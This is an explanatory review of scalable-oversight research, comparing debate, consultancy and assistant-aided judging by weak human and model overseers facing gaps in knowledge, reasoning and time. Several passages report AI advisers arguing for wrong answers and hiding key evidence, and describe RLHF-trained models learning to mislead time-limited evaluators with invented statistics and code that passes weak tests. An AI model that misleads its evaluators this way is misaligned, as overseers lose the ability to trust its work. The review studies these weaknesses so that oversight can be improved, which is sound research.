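# Simulating weak overseers: gaps in knowledge, reasoning and time

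## Three ways an overseer can be weaker than the system it judges

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better at a task than its overseer, the person or model that must decide whether the system's output is right. Developers train language models partly by having people rate or compare a model's answers, then pushing the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that once they can't, training teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Researchers have proposed procedures for helping overseers who can't judge the output unaided, and many of these use AI systems to help with the checking.

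Such a procedure is hard to test because no human can check the tasks people worry about, so nobody can find out whether it worked on them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, put known answers first in their list of requirements for a useful experiment, but they note that if the questions of real interest came with a source of truth, developers would simply train on that. They propose starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The experimenter therefore has to arrange for the overseer to be unable to settle the question.

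A second reason for simulating the weakness is that researchers had no real case to study, because no AI system yet exceeded human abilities in every area, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) observed in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. That reason weakens as models improve, but researchers still need known answers, which they would lack for a system that surpasses every expert.

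### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed the usual design in 2021 and called it sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues, who adapted it for a first experiment, describe three parties. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most of the required ability, but can't be relied on to use it as asked. The experts have everything they need to judge the work. The model's ability at the task therefore falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

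The non-experts work with the model, using the oversight technique under test, until they are convinced that the model performs well. They can't ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written. The experts then score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get reliably sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. Keeping the experts out until the end makes the exercise informative, because the non-experts must decide for themselves whether they have succeeded, as people overseeing a superhuman system would have to. Here, though, the experts can tell them afterwards if they were wrong.

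Experimenters often simplify this set-up. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer key of an existing test. Many later experiments also use a smaller language model in place of the non-experts. The stand-in for the future human overseer can be a weaker model, a model under special instructions or a person given a handicap, and this choice determines what kind of weakness the experiment contains. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, concede that every existing set-up, including their own, only approximates the real case.

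### Debate, consultancy and the direct answer

In experiments, the overseer is called the judge. Researchers have tested debate more often than any other procedure on judges with a built-in weakness. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems, or two people playing their part, argue for opposing answers to a question, and the judge picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge can reach answers they could not have found alone, because following an argument takes less ability than inventing it.

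Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison to see what the second debater adds. The judge questions a single adviser, whom the experimenters assign the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. A judge who always goes along with the adviser therefore scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing between two answers. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a lone expert may be working against the rater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The analogy is imperfect because a deployed model may well be right more than half the time.

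Neither procedure's results mean much without the direct-answer baseline, which is the judge's accuracy when it answers alone. A judge that scores 80 per cent after a debate might have scored the same before it. For questions about a text, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) measures this baseline twice, once with the text hidden from the judge and once with it supplied. The difference between the two scores shows how much access to the text improves that judge's accuracy. Carro and colleagues instead measure the baseline by asking judges for an answer before the debate, then ask the same judges again after it.

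### The three gaps

Bowman and colleagues' non-experts lack "skills or knowledge", which covers both people who don't have the facts and people who have them but can't reason from them. A capable person who is short of time may do no better than either.

Suppose an AI system has read a sixty-page lease and answered whether the tenant may sublet for six months, and a judge must decide whether to accept its answer. The correct answer is yes, but showing this takes two clauses. Clause 40 bars everyone except a "permitted occupier" from using the premises, and the definitions on page 3 make any subtenant with a term of less than a year a permitted occupier. The judge could fail in three ways.

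An overseer has a **knowledge gap** when it lacks facts that the AI system has, for example because its copy of a document is missing a page. Papers often call this information asymmetry.

(b) The judge has all sixty pages and has read both clauses with care, yet does not see that together they allow the sublet. This is a **reasoning gap**: the overseer has the same facts but cannot draw or check the inferences that the AI system can. (Most adults could manage two clauses. A dozen, with exceptions to the exceptions, would defeat many of them.)

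(c) The judge has the whole lease and could easily follow the reasoning, but has only two minutes. This is a **time gap**, where the overseer could reach the right judgement, but not within the time, attention or computation allowed. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) describes the general case, in which an AI system takes many actions and people could understand any one of them if they investigated it for long enough, but can't spend that long on each.

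Scores alone can't distinguish a judge that lacks knowledge from one that lacks reasoning ability or time, since all three end up guessing or getting the answer wrong. We can identify the gap by changing one factor at a time and seeing which change closes it: giving the judge the missing information, substituting a better reasoner, or allowing the same judge more time.

| | Supply page 3 | Bring in a better reasoner | Allow an afternoon |
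|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Page 3 is missing | Closes the gap | No help | No help, unless the judge can go and find another copy |
| (b) The judge cannot combine the clauses | The judge already has it | Closes the gap | Helps some judges |
| (c) The judge has two minutes | The judge already has it, though a pointer to it would help | Helps a little, if the reasoner also reads faster | Closes the gap |

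Unlike the others, the failure in (a) can't be fixed by better reasoning, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states this limit formally. Let P(s) be what a judge perceives of a case s. The judge computes its verdict from that perception, so the verdict has the form g(P(s)) for some function g. If two cases look identical to the judge, then P(s) = P(s′), and so g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)) for any g. Suppose a second lease differs from the first only on page 3, where the definition of permitted occupier leaves out subtenants. With page 3 gone, the judge sees the same fifty-nine pages in both cases, so it must return the same verdict on both and be wrong about one of them, however well it reasons. Mahran adds that telling two cases apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient. The judge in (b) illustrates this, since it can see that the two leases differ but still can't say which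 of them allows the sublet.

A helper is useful to the judge in (a) only if it adds something the judge can check. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin toss that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. Debate is useless there because each side can claim whatever it likes. Similarly, if two debaters only contradict each other about page 3, the judge can't tell who is right. The debaters need a way to show a line from that page that the judge can trust is genuine.

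The judge in (b) needs someone to walk through the inference in steps small enough to follow, while the judge in (c) needs to know which two pages to open. A procedure could easily be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other, so a result for one gap may not hold for another. Michael and colleagues, whose judges could not see the text under discussion, say it is unclear whether their findings would extend to differences in reasoning skill. Kenton and colleagues wanted experiments in which the gap comes from several capabilities and not from hidden information alone.

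### Where the gaps run together

The remedies are less separate than they look in the table, because a judge who can search can use extra time to find missing facts. A judge who is missing page 3 but has a telephone and a free week can ask the landlord for another copy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could quote a little of a hidden story each round, so an endless debate would have shown the judge all of it. The quotation limits allowed at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story per round, so quoting the whole story would have taken some fifty-five rounds. The experimenters discouraged long debates by deducting a little from the judge's score for every extra round, and this limit on time kept the knowledge gap open.

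A lack of time can also create a gap in knowledge. When the two minutes are up, the judge in (c) knows no more about an unread page than if it had been torn out. Bowman and colleagues relied on this when they gave people five minutes with a story that takes fifteen to thirty to read. The difference matters for any helper, because a judge in a hurry, unlike a judge who doesn't have the page, can turn to page 3 when told to look there and check whether the helper was honest about it.

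Knowledge also reduces how much reasoning a judge has to do. A lawyer who has handled fifty leases of this type may already know that they allow short sublets, and a layperson could learn it from a court ruling on identical clauses. A document can therefore close a reasoning gap if it already contains the conclusion, so the remedy test must give the judge only the material that the AI system worked from, not anyone's finished answer. Even then, a lack of expertise tends to involve gaps in both knowledge and reasoning. The people without medical training in Cotra's example lack both medical facts and practice in reasoning with them, and a textbook would give them only the facts.

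Reasoning and time are the hardest pair to separate. Irving and Askell group them under limited cognitive capacity, which covers questions that need more computation than a person can manage, "especially in a short period of time". Whether a reasoning gap is really a time gap depends on where the judge gets stuck. Suppose the lease has 200 clauses, and the judge doesn't know which two belong together but would see the point at once if shown the right pair. There are 19,900 pairs. At a minute each, checking them all would take about 330 hours, so this is a time gap, though a large one. If the answer depends on three clauses, there are 1,313,400 combinations, which would take roughly eleven years of full-time work. Shlegeris grants that for subtle enough actions, when one check would cost more than the whole project's budget, there is no longer a difference between being unable to afford the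 check and being unable to do it at all.

Some failures of reasoning persist however much time the judge has, though. A judge could study the right two clauses for another year and still not see what follows from them. Irving and Askell suggest defining the right answer as the one a person would give with their biases pointed out to them, access to all the world's knowledge, and as long as they liked to think. This is close to the remedy test, but it doesn't include a better reasoner, so it assumes that enough time can make up for a lack of ability. They add that real people may not behave so neatly. For an experimenter, "more hours" should probably mean the number of hours somebody would actually pay for, and any failures that remain after that should count as a reasoning gap.

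Prior beliefs and biases can also weaken a judge, separately from gaps in knowledge, reasoning and time. A judge who has been a landlord for thirty years and is sure that no lease allows subletting may have every page, the skill to combine clauses and a free afternoon, and still find reasons to discount page 3. Trust in the model can also bias a judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by GPT-4, told them that the model was right most of the time but not always, and let them check its claims online. Checking online left them more confident in the model's answers even where those answers were wrong, so extra facts and time did not remove the bias. Carro and colleagues treat belief as a separate variable and sort their judges by whether they start with a true or a false view of the topic. Michael and colleagues' judges almost all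 began near even odds, because the stories were fiction they had never read, so that experiment leaves open how debate would fare with a judge whose mind was already made up.

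## Judges who cannot see the text: debates about hidden stories

The easiest way to give a judge a knowledge gap is to hide a document that the debaters have read. Michael and colleagues did this with science-fiction short stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The stories came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that supplies questions and answers for each text. The researchers kept only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of context would answer, because a debater could settle those with a single quotation. The judge chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

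Because the stories are fiction, judges had almost no relevant knowledge beforehand. In 91 per cent of the debates, their initial estimate for each answer was between 45 and 55 per cent. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, since a judge who has heard a story discussed already knows something about it. Each new story creates a knowledge gap of roughly the same size, whereas with a real subject such as medicine, judges would learn a little about the field from every case and the gap would gradually shrink.

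### Debates between people

Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and the last was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the debaters then alternated, and the judge could ask questions or end the debate at any point. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes, which the software highlighted in yellow to show that they came word for word from the story. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice these limits, so the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

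Judges competed for the best average score under this rule:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of rounds. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who says 50 per cent without hearing any debate scores −1. Because of the logarithm, judges get the best expected score by reporting their true confidence. A judge who is 70 per cent sure and reports that figure can expect about −0.88 before the deduction for rounds. If the same judge claims to be 99 per cent sure, the expected score drops to about −2.0, because a wrong answer, which still has a 30 per cent chance, is penalised much more heavily. The second term lowers the score for each round used. At 90 per cent confidence, another round is worthwhile if it would raise the judge's confidence by two percentage points.

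The debate about one of the stories, "The Cool War", shows how the rule works. A Soviet spy called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans, and the tempting wrong answer is that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States". After one round the judge gave the wrong answer a probability of 70 per cent. The honest debater then quoted a later passage, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. After three rounds the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 99 per cent, for a score of log₂(0.99) − 0.15, or about −0.16.

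Another judge faced the same question with a single adviser, who was arguing for the wrong answer. The adviser kept citing the line about a disturbance. The judge asked what evidence the other side might use and requested the first and last 500 characters of the story, but the adviser never revealed that Pashkov had planted the invoice. After eleven rounds the judge suspected that something was missing, but gave the correct answer a probability of only 40 per cent. The judge's score was log₂(0.4) − 0.55, or about −1.87, much worse than guessing at the start. Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the contrast between them is sharper than usual.

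Overall, judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, so judges in consultancy would have scored better by guessing immediately. Michael and colleagues estimate that judges could reach at most about 92.5 per cent accuracy, because some of the "correct" answers are open to dispute.

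The ten-point difference is encouraging but not strong evidence. If the two procedures were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time (p = 0.04), and the researchers did not correct for the other comparisons in the experiment. Julian Michael, the lead author, has defended this by saying that this was the comparison where the team expected a difference from the start. The team also introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection, by which time the mix of participants had changed. The difference was only just statistically significant after an adjustment for differences between judges (p = 0.049).

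### Why judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every wrong verdict and tagged it with one or more causes. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition, so the percentages are rough. In 52 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. The knowledge gap explains this, since the judge doesn't know which passage to ask for and the adviser has no reason to mention it.

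In a debate the opponent can supply that passage, and the errors there mostly had other causes. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, the honest debater neglected important evidence in the story. In 38 per cent the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 33 per cent the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after changing their mind. So even in an experiment about missing facts, judges often failed because they didn't pay attention to facts they already had. More careful judges would probably do better. The two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, although both had co-written the paper.

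The researchers also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, with people still judging, and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 was a poor liar. When it was the sole adviser, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent if it argued for the right one. Dishonest human advisers, by contrast, fooled judges 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was also bad at finding evidence. It quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. A judge who can't see the story depends on the debaters to find the right passages, and if both debaters miss them, the judge never sees them.

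### Model debaters and model judges

A few months later, better models and more careful selection of their arguments produced a clear benefit. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden stories but used only language models as debaters. The judges included both models and people. The main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and a model that could not see the story picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. Software marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

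| | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

The "no help" column gives the direct-answer baseline. The human figure in that column is less certain than the model's because it comes from a separate trial on 24 questions, while the main human test used 47. The last human figure comes from the QuALITY paper, which tested people on a broader set of hard questions.

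The figures for the model judge allow a more useful comparison than raw accuracy. Khan and colleagues calculate the share of the gap that a procedure closes:

(accuracy with help − accuracy without help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy without help)

Debate gave the judge about 62 per cent of the benefit of reading the story, or (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), and consultancy gave about 13 per cent.

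The same figures confirm that missing facts caused most of the judge's weakness, since giving the model the story raises its accuracy from chance to 92.5 per cent without changing its ability to reason. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests whether better reasoning can make up for missing facts, on a task where models look for errors that contradict a source document. A leading model without the source scored 0.119 below a mid-range model that had it. The text remained consistent with itself despite the errors, so checking it for contradictions could not expose them. The comparison covers only a narrow range of judges, but its result is what a pure knowledge gap should produce.

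Khan and colleagues' results also suggest that judges' accuracy depended mostly on verified quotations. Model judges became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote the text, and more accurate than usual when debaters could only quote it. The debaters' own words therefore helped the dishonest side on balance. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mainly on the quotations. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence.

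People judging these debates were wrong in 12 per cent of them and in 22 per cent of consultancies. Their mistakes in debates had much the same causes as those of Michael and colleagues' judges. In 67 per cent of the failed debates, the honest side had chosen or used its quotations badly. Only 14 per cent of the failed debates involved an answer that required large inferences beyond the text, so difficult reasoning was rarely the problem.

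Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, which they measured by how often each debater beat others, whichever answer it had to defend. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. Extra skill helped debaters defend either answer, but it helped more with the right one, presumably because the story offers better quotations for it. This is the most hopeful result for debate, since it suggests that the procedure could improve as models do. But it comes from stories that contain quotable evidence for the right answer, and it may not hold elsewhere.

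### Judges too weak to benefit

Debate helped GPT-4-Turbo a great deal as a judge, but according to Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, it helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear benefit for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after the second round of debate. They advise against using any judge weaker than GPT-4-Turbo, because trivial features of one side's argument mislead weaker models.

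None of these judges could see the story, and all could read the same quotations. The difference is most likely because GPT-3.5-Turbo had a reasoning gap as well as a knowledge gap, and could not weigh the evidence. A judge evidently needs a certain level of ability to benefit much from being given facts. The success with GPT-4-Turbo is therefore weak evidence about an overseer who would struggle to follow the argument.

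### Training models to debate

Choosing the best of sixteen speeches doesn't change the model that writes them, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debater itself in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used a small model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate transcripts from the two earlier experiments. The model then debated copies of itself. On each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued to the end from each. Each speech's score came from the judge's final confidence in the model's side, averaged over the possible endings, and not from the answer key. Training pushed the model towards the speech with the higher score.

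The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues had trained on the verdicts of human judges because the original version agreed with a lone adviser 72 per cent of the time. It was much more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not see the story. The experiment is therefore an unusually pure example of a knowledge gap.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 per cent. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points on a set of 433 questions. An adviser trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had at the start of training. The trained adviser quoted fewer, though that trend was barely significant. In its second speech, it mostly repeated quotations from its first.

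Arnesen and colleagues also tested which part of a debate helps the judge. With one adviser, accuracy averaged 68 per cent. When the judge heard two advisers separately, one for each answer, and the researchers averaged its verdicts, accuracy was 72 per cent. Showing the judge both advisers' speeches together raised this to 75 per cent, and a debate in which each side could reply to the other raised it to 77 per cent. Most of the nine-point improvement therefore came from seeing evidence for both answers. Replies added two points at most, and single-round debates, which left no room for replies, worked just as well as two-round ones.

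In this experiment, debate worked more by showing the judge more of the story, which is what a judge with a knowledge gap needs, than by exposing lies. A small model may be bad at rebuttal, so rebuttal could have a larger effect with stronger debaters. A judge who already has all the facts would gain nothing from more quotations, so debate would have to help that judge through rebuttal, which made little difference here.

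### The objection that both sides are equally clever

When Khan and colleagues published their results, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that hidden-story debates effectively assume that the AI and its judge are equally intelligent and differ only in what they know. He said the future might look like that, but this was far from certain. He also understood that debate had failed on several other tasks, so he thought readers should treat the result as a case where debate works well, not as a success on a randomly chosen task. As a more natural test, he suggested physics questions judged by a notably weaker model, with that model's own attempts at the questions as the baseline.

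Greenblatt nevertheless thought hidden stories were probably a reasonable choice at the time, because only the most powerful models seemed able to judge a debate at all. GPT-3.5 would be too weak a judge, and GPT-4 would be so close in ability to the debaters that any effect would be hard to measure.

Valentine agreed that debate needed testing in other domains and promised to qualify the abstract of Khan and colleagues' paper. A later version names the reading task and describes the judges as "otherwise as capable". The researchers had tried debate without hidden text before they turned to stories, and it had failed. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than a single model answering alone on nine of ten tests. When Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4, its accuracy did not improve either.

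Valentine thought debate failed with GPT-4 as both debater and judge because it could do little to help the judge. The transcript mostly added noise when the judge could already answer a question, and when it couldn't, debaters of the same ability didn't know enough to make valid arguments. He did not count these failures as strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on this work and had not trained any models.

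He wanted to see a test run once GPT-5 came out, with GPT-4 judging debates in which no information was hidden, on tasks where GPT-5 alone did much better than GPT-4 alone. If debate failed to raise GPT-4's accuracy, he would think less of debate. This test would replace the knowledge gap with a gap in ability. Researchers have since run experiments of this kind, including those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the judge sees the whole problem.

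The experimenters largely accept Greenblatt's point. Khan and colleagues list it among their limitations, noting that stronger models may in future differ from their overseers in reasoning or some other skill. Arnesen and colleagues say that access to a text may not be the best proxy for such a difference. Kenton and colleagues say that tasks with a hidden article model "a specific kind of weak-strong gap", and Carro and colleagues weakened their judges in several ways to avoid relying on a single one. Hidden stories are still used, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), probably because they are easy to set up and score.

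### Half an hour's reading

A hidden story is a mild test even of missing knowledge. Julian Michael has pointed out that the debaters' only advantage over the judge is a story that takes about half an hour to read. He explained that the gap has to be small because the experimenters need a fresh one for each new question someone judges. He expects debate to help more as the gap grows, since a lone adviser's deception is easier to detect when there is less to hide. The experiments that gave judges brief access to the same stories found no benefit from debate, which fits this view, though they also differed in other ways.

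A larger gap could also make debate harder. The debaters in these experiments could settle most questions with a few short quotations, because the evidence was in one place and in plain English. Michael and colleagues warn that some knowledge may not come in that form, such as an expert's intuition or a complex pattern learned from many examples. A doctor who has seen ten thousand chest X-rays may be right about a faint shadow but have no passage to quote. A document could not make up for a judge's lack of that experience, and two debaters with 250 characters of certified evidence each might do little to help.

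## Judges who see the text but have little time

Before Michael and colleagues hid the stories, other researchers at New York University had tested debate with judges who could open the whole story but had no time to read it. These judges had a time gap rather than a knowledge gap, and the debaters' arguments did not help them.

### Ninety seconds with a story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY, the test that the hidden-story experiments also used. For each question, the researchers collected one argument for the correct answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. Neither argument replied to the other. When a judge chose the answer a writer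 had defended, the writer earned ten cents if it was correct and fifty cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer, which revealed the story. They were given only the story for some questions, the story and the writers' quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest. Clicking a quotation took the judge to its place in the story.

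| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by four to ten percentage points, depending on the type of question, and adding the arguments lowered it by two to five. The title's conclusion about debate is therefore about the arguments, since judges who got both still did slightly better than judges who got only the story. A time gap should produce roughly this pattern, because a quotation with a link shows a hurried judge where to look.

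Many judges probably didn't read the arguments properly. Two full-length arguments take about forty seconds to read, but the median judge spent only three seconds longer with them than without. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, in some cases after the arguments had misled them. Judges who read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

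It isn't clear that the time limit held these judges back. The median judge finished within 70 seconds in every condition, and those who took longer were no more accurate. Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in pilot rounds, and the choice made almost no difference. But an extra minute lets judges read little more of such long stories, and Parrish and colleagues concede that two minutes may still have been so short that people rushed as much as they did with one.

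An obvious weakness of this design is that neither side responded to the other's argument. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid professional writers to add a counter-argument for each side. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges after a trial, and allowed them five minutes for each judgement. (Michael and colleagues later gave the limit as 90 seconds for both experiments, but it was longer in this one.) In the trial, these judges had typically spent about two minutes with the story, though they were allowed up to five.

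Judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, and they could abstain. On the second verdict, judges with only the story and quotations were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. Judges who also had the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, up from 60 per cent. Judges abstained more, and they were wrong about as often with the arguments (13.3 per cent) as without them (13.7 per cent). None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

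Poorly written arguments probably don't explain why debate failed to help. The researchers rated the arguments from four stories, and both sides averaged above seven out of ten. Most of the counter-arguments addressed the argument they were attacking. But the experiment had no condition in which judges saw only the story, so it shows only that debate added nothing to a set of well-chosen quotations.

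### An assistant that can search the story

Bowman and colleagues also gave people five minutes with a QuALITY story, and found that help made a large difference. Participants could ask a chat assistant anything about the story. The assistant, a language model with 52 billion parameters, had the full text but often made mistakes. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that they would get less than three-quarters right if they just asked it for the answer.

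A separate group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of practice questions from school, university and professional exams. This group had no time limit, but many of the questions needed specialist knowledge. Questions in both tests had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

| | Person alone | Model alone | Model, best method | Person with model | Combined vote of four people with model | Experts (published estimate) |
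|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, five minutes | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| MMLU, no time limit | 57.2% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 78.0% | 90.0% |

In the "best method" column, the model reasoned step by step twenty times and gave the answer from the attempt that a second model rated highest. People working with the model scored about ten points higher than this method on both tests.

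The results are encouraging, but each human figure comes from four people answering 100 questions. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without the assistant; the one reading stories scored 89 per cent and the one taking exams scored 84 per cent. Sandwiching requires this, but it also removed the two people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody overseeing a superhuman system could do. This probably mattered less than it might seem, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

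The stories involve a time gap, while the exam questions involve a knowledge gap and perhaps a reasoning gap, so participants worked differently on each. With the stories, they asked the assistant for a passage containing the answer and then searched the text to make sure the passage was real. Even a paraphrase might mention something distinctive, such as a radium gun, that they could search for. The exam questions had no text to search, so participants asked the assistant about each option separately, wiping its memory in between, to see whether its answers agreed.

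Cross-examination was a poorer substitute for checking than it appears from accuracy alone. Bowman and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between people's confidence and how often they were right. With the assistant, this error fell from 17 points to 7 on the stories but rose from 6 to 12 on the exams, where people became more accurate but worse at knowing when they were wrong. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 88 per cent of the time on the stories and 81 per cent on the exams.

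One of the confident errors was about a 1939 experiment on leadership styles by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The question was which style had produced the most work, and the correct answer was authoritarian. The participant asked about the laissez-faire and authoritarian styles in separate conversations, and the assistant ruled out both with plausible detail. Its two replies weren't quite consistent about which style had produced the most work, but the participant chose "democratic". Reading a description of the experiment for five minutes would have given the participant the correct answer.

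People have less to add when the model is better. Bowman and colleagues' assistant was right only 57 to 59 per cent of the time when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues tested similar setups with a stronger model, across several subjects, and found no overall advantage for people given extra help. They note that it is hard to improve on a model that is already highly accurate, or on a person who simply consults one.

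### Answers that pass a quick check

Bowman and colleagues' assistant made mistakes, but nobody had trained it to make them hard for a person to catch in five minutes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) unintentionally trains models to do this. In RLHF, developers build a scoring model that predicts human approval, then train the main model to get high scores from it.

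The researchers tried two scoring models for questions about QuALITY stories, one based on verdicts from Khan and colleagues' judges and the other on the preferences of people using chatbots. They used a cruder score for programming problems. People in a pilot had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so a program got full marks if it passed the two easiest tests.

The researchers then asked people to evaluate answers that small models gave before and after this training. Thirty-five people judged the story answers, with three minutes and the full text for each. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

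| | Wrong verdicts, before training | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, score from Khan and colleagues' judges | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, score from chatbot users | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 points more often. In the first row, evaluators were right less than half the time. They were making an effort, since those judging stories used their full three minutes both before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

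The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The models' faulty programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator typically wrote, even when they failed more of the official tests than the original model's programs did. The programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on their own tests.

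Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not vary the time limit, so it is unclear how much of this is due to it. People who read the stories without a time limit produced the answer key, so people can answer these questions given enough time, at least when no one is arguing for the wrong answer. More time might have helped less with the programs, because some of the students might have missed the bugs even with a whole afternoon. Khan and colleagues' judges had no time limit but could not see the stories. A model trained on what convinced them went on to mislead people who could see the stories but had little time, so the two kinds of judge may share some weaknesses.

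The flawed score seems to be the cause. When the researchers trained a model on whether its answers were actually correct, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Changing the time allowed

Few experiments vary only the reviewer's time. The clearest recent one is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, while shown an AI system's estimate. In both rounds, half the images had a time limit.

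The AI system improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm from the time limit. But in about 7 per cent of cases, it led an expert who had been right alone to switch to a wrong estimate. The time limit made the errors from these reversals larger, though not more common, because experts in a hurry moved further towards the system's figure. So in this task, time pressure mostly affected how much weight experts gave to the advice. The advice was only a number, however, and an overseer with an argument to read might react differently.

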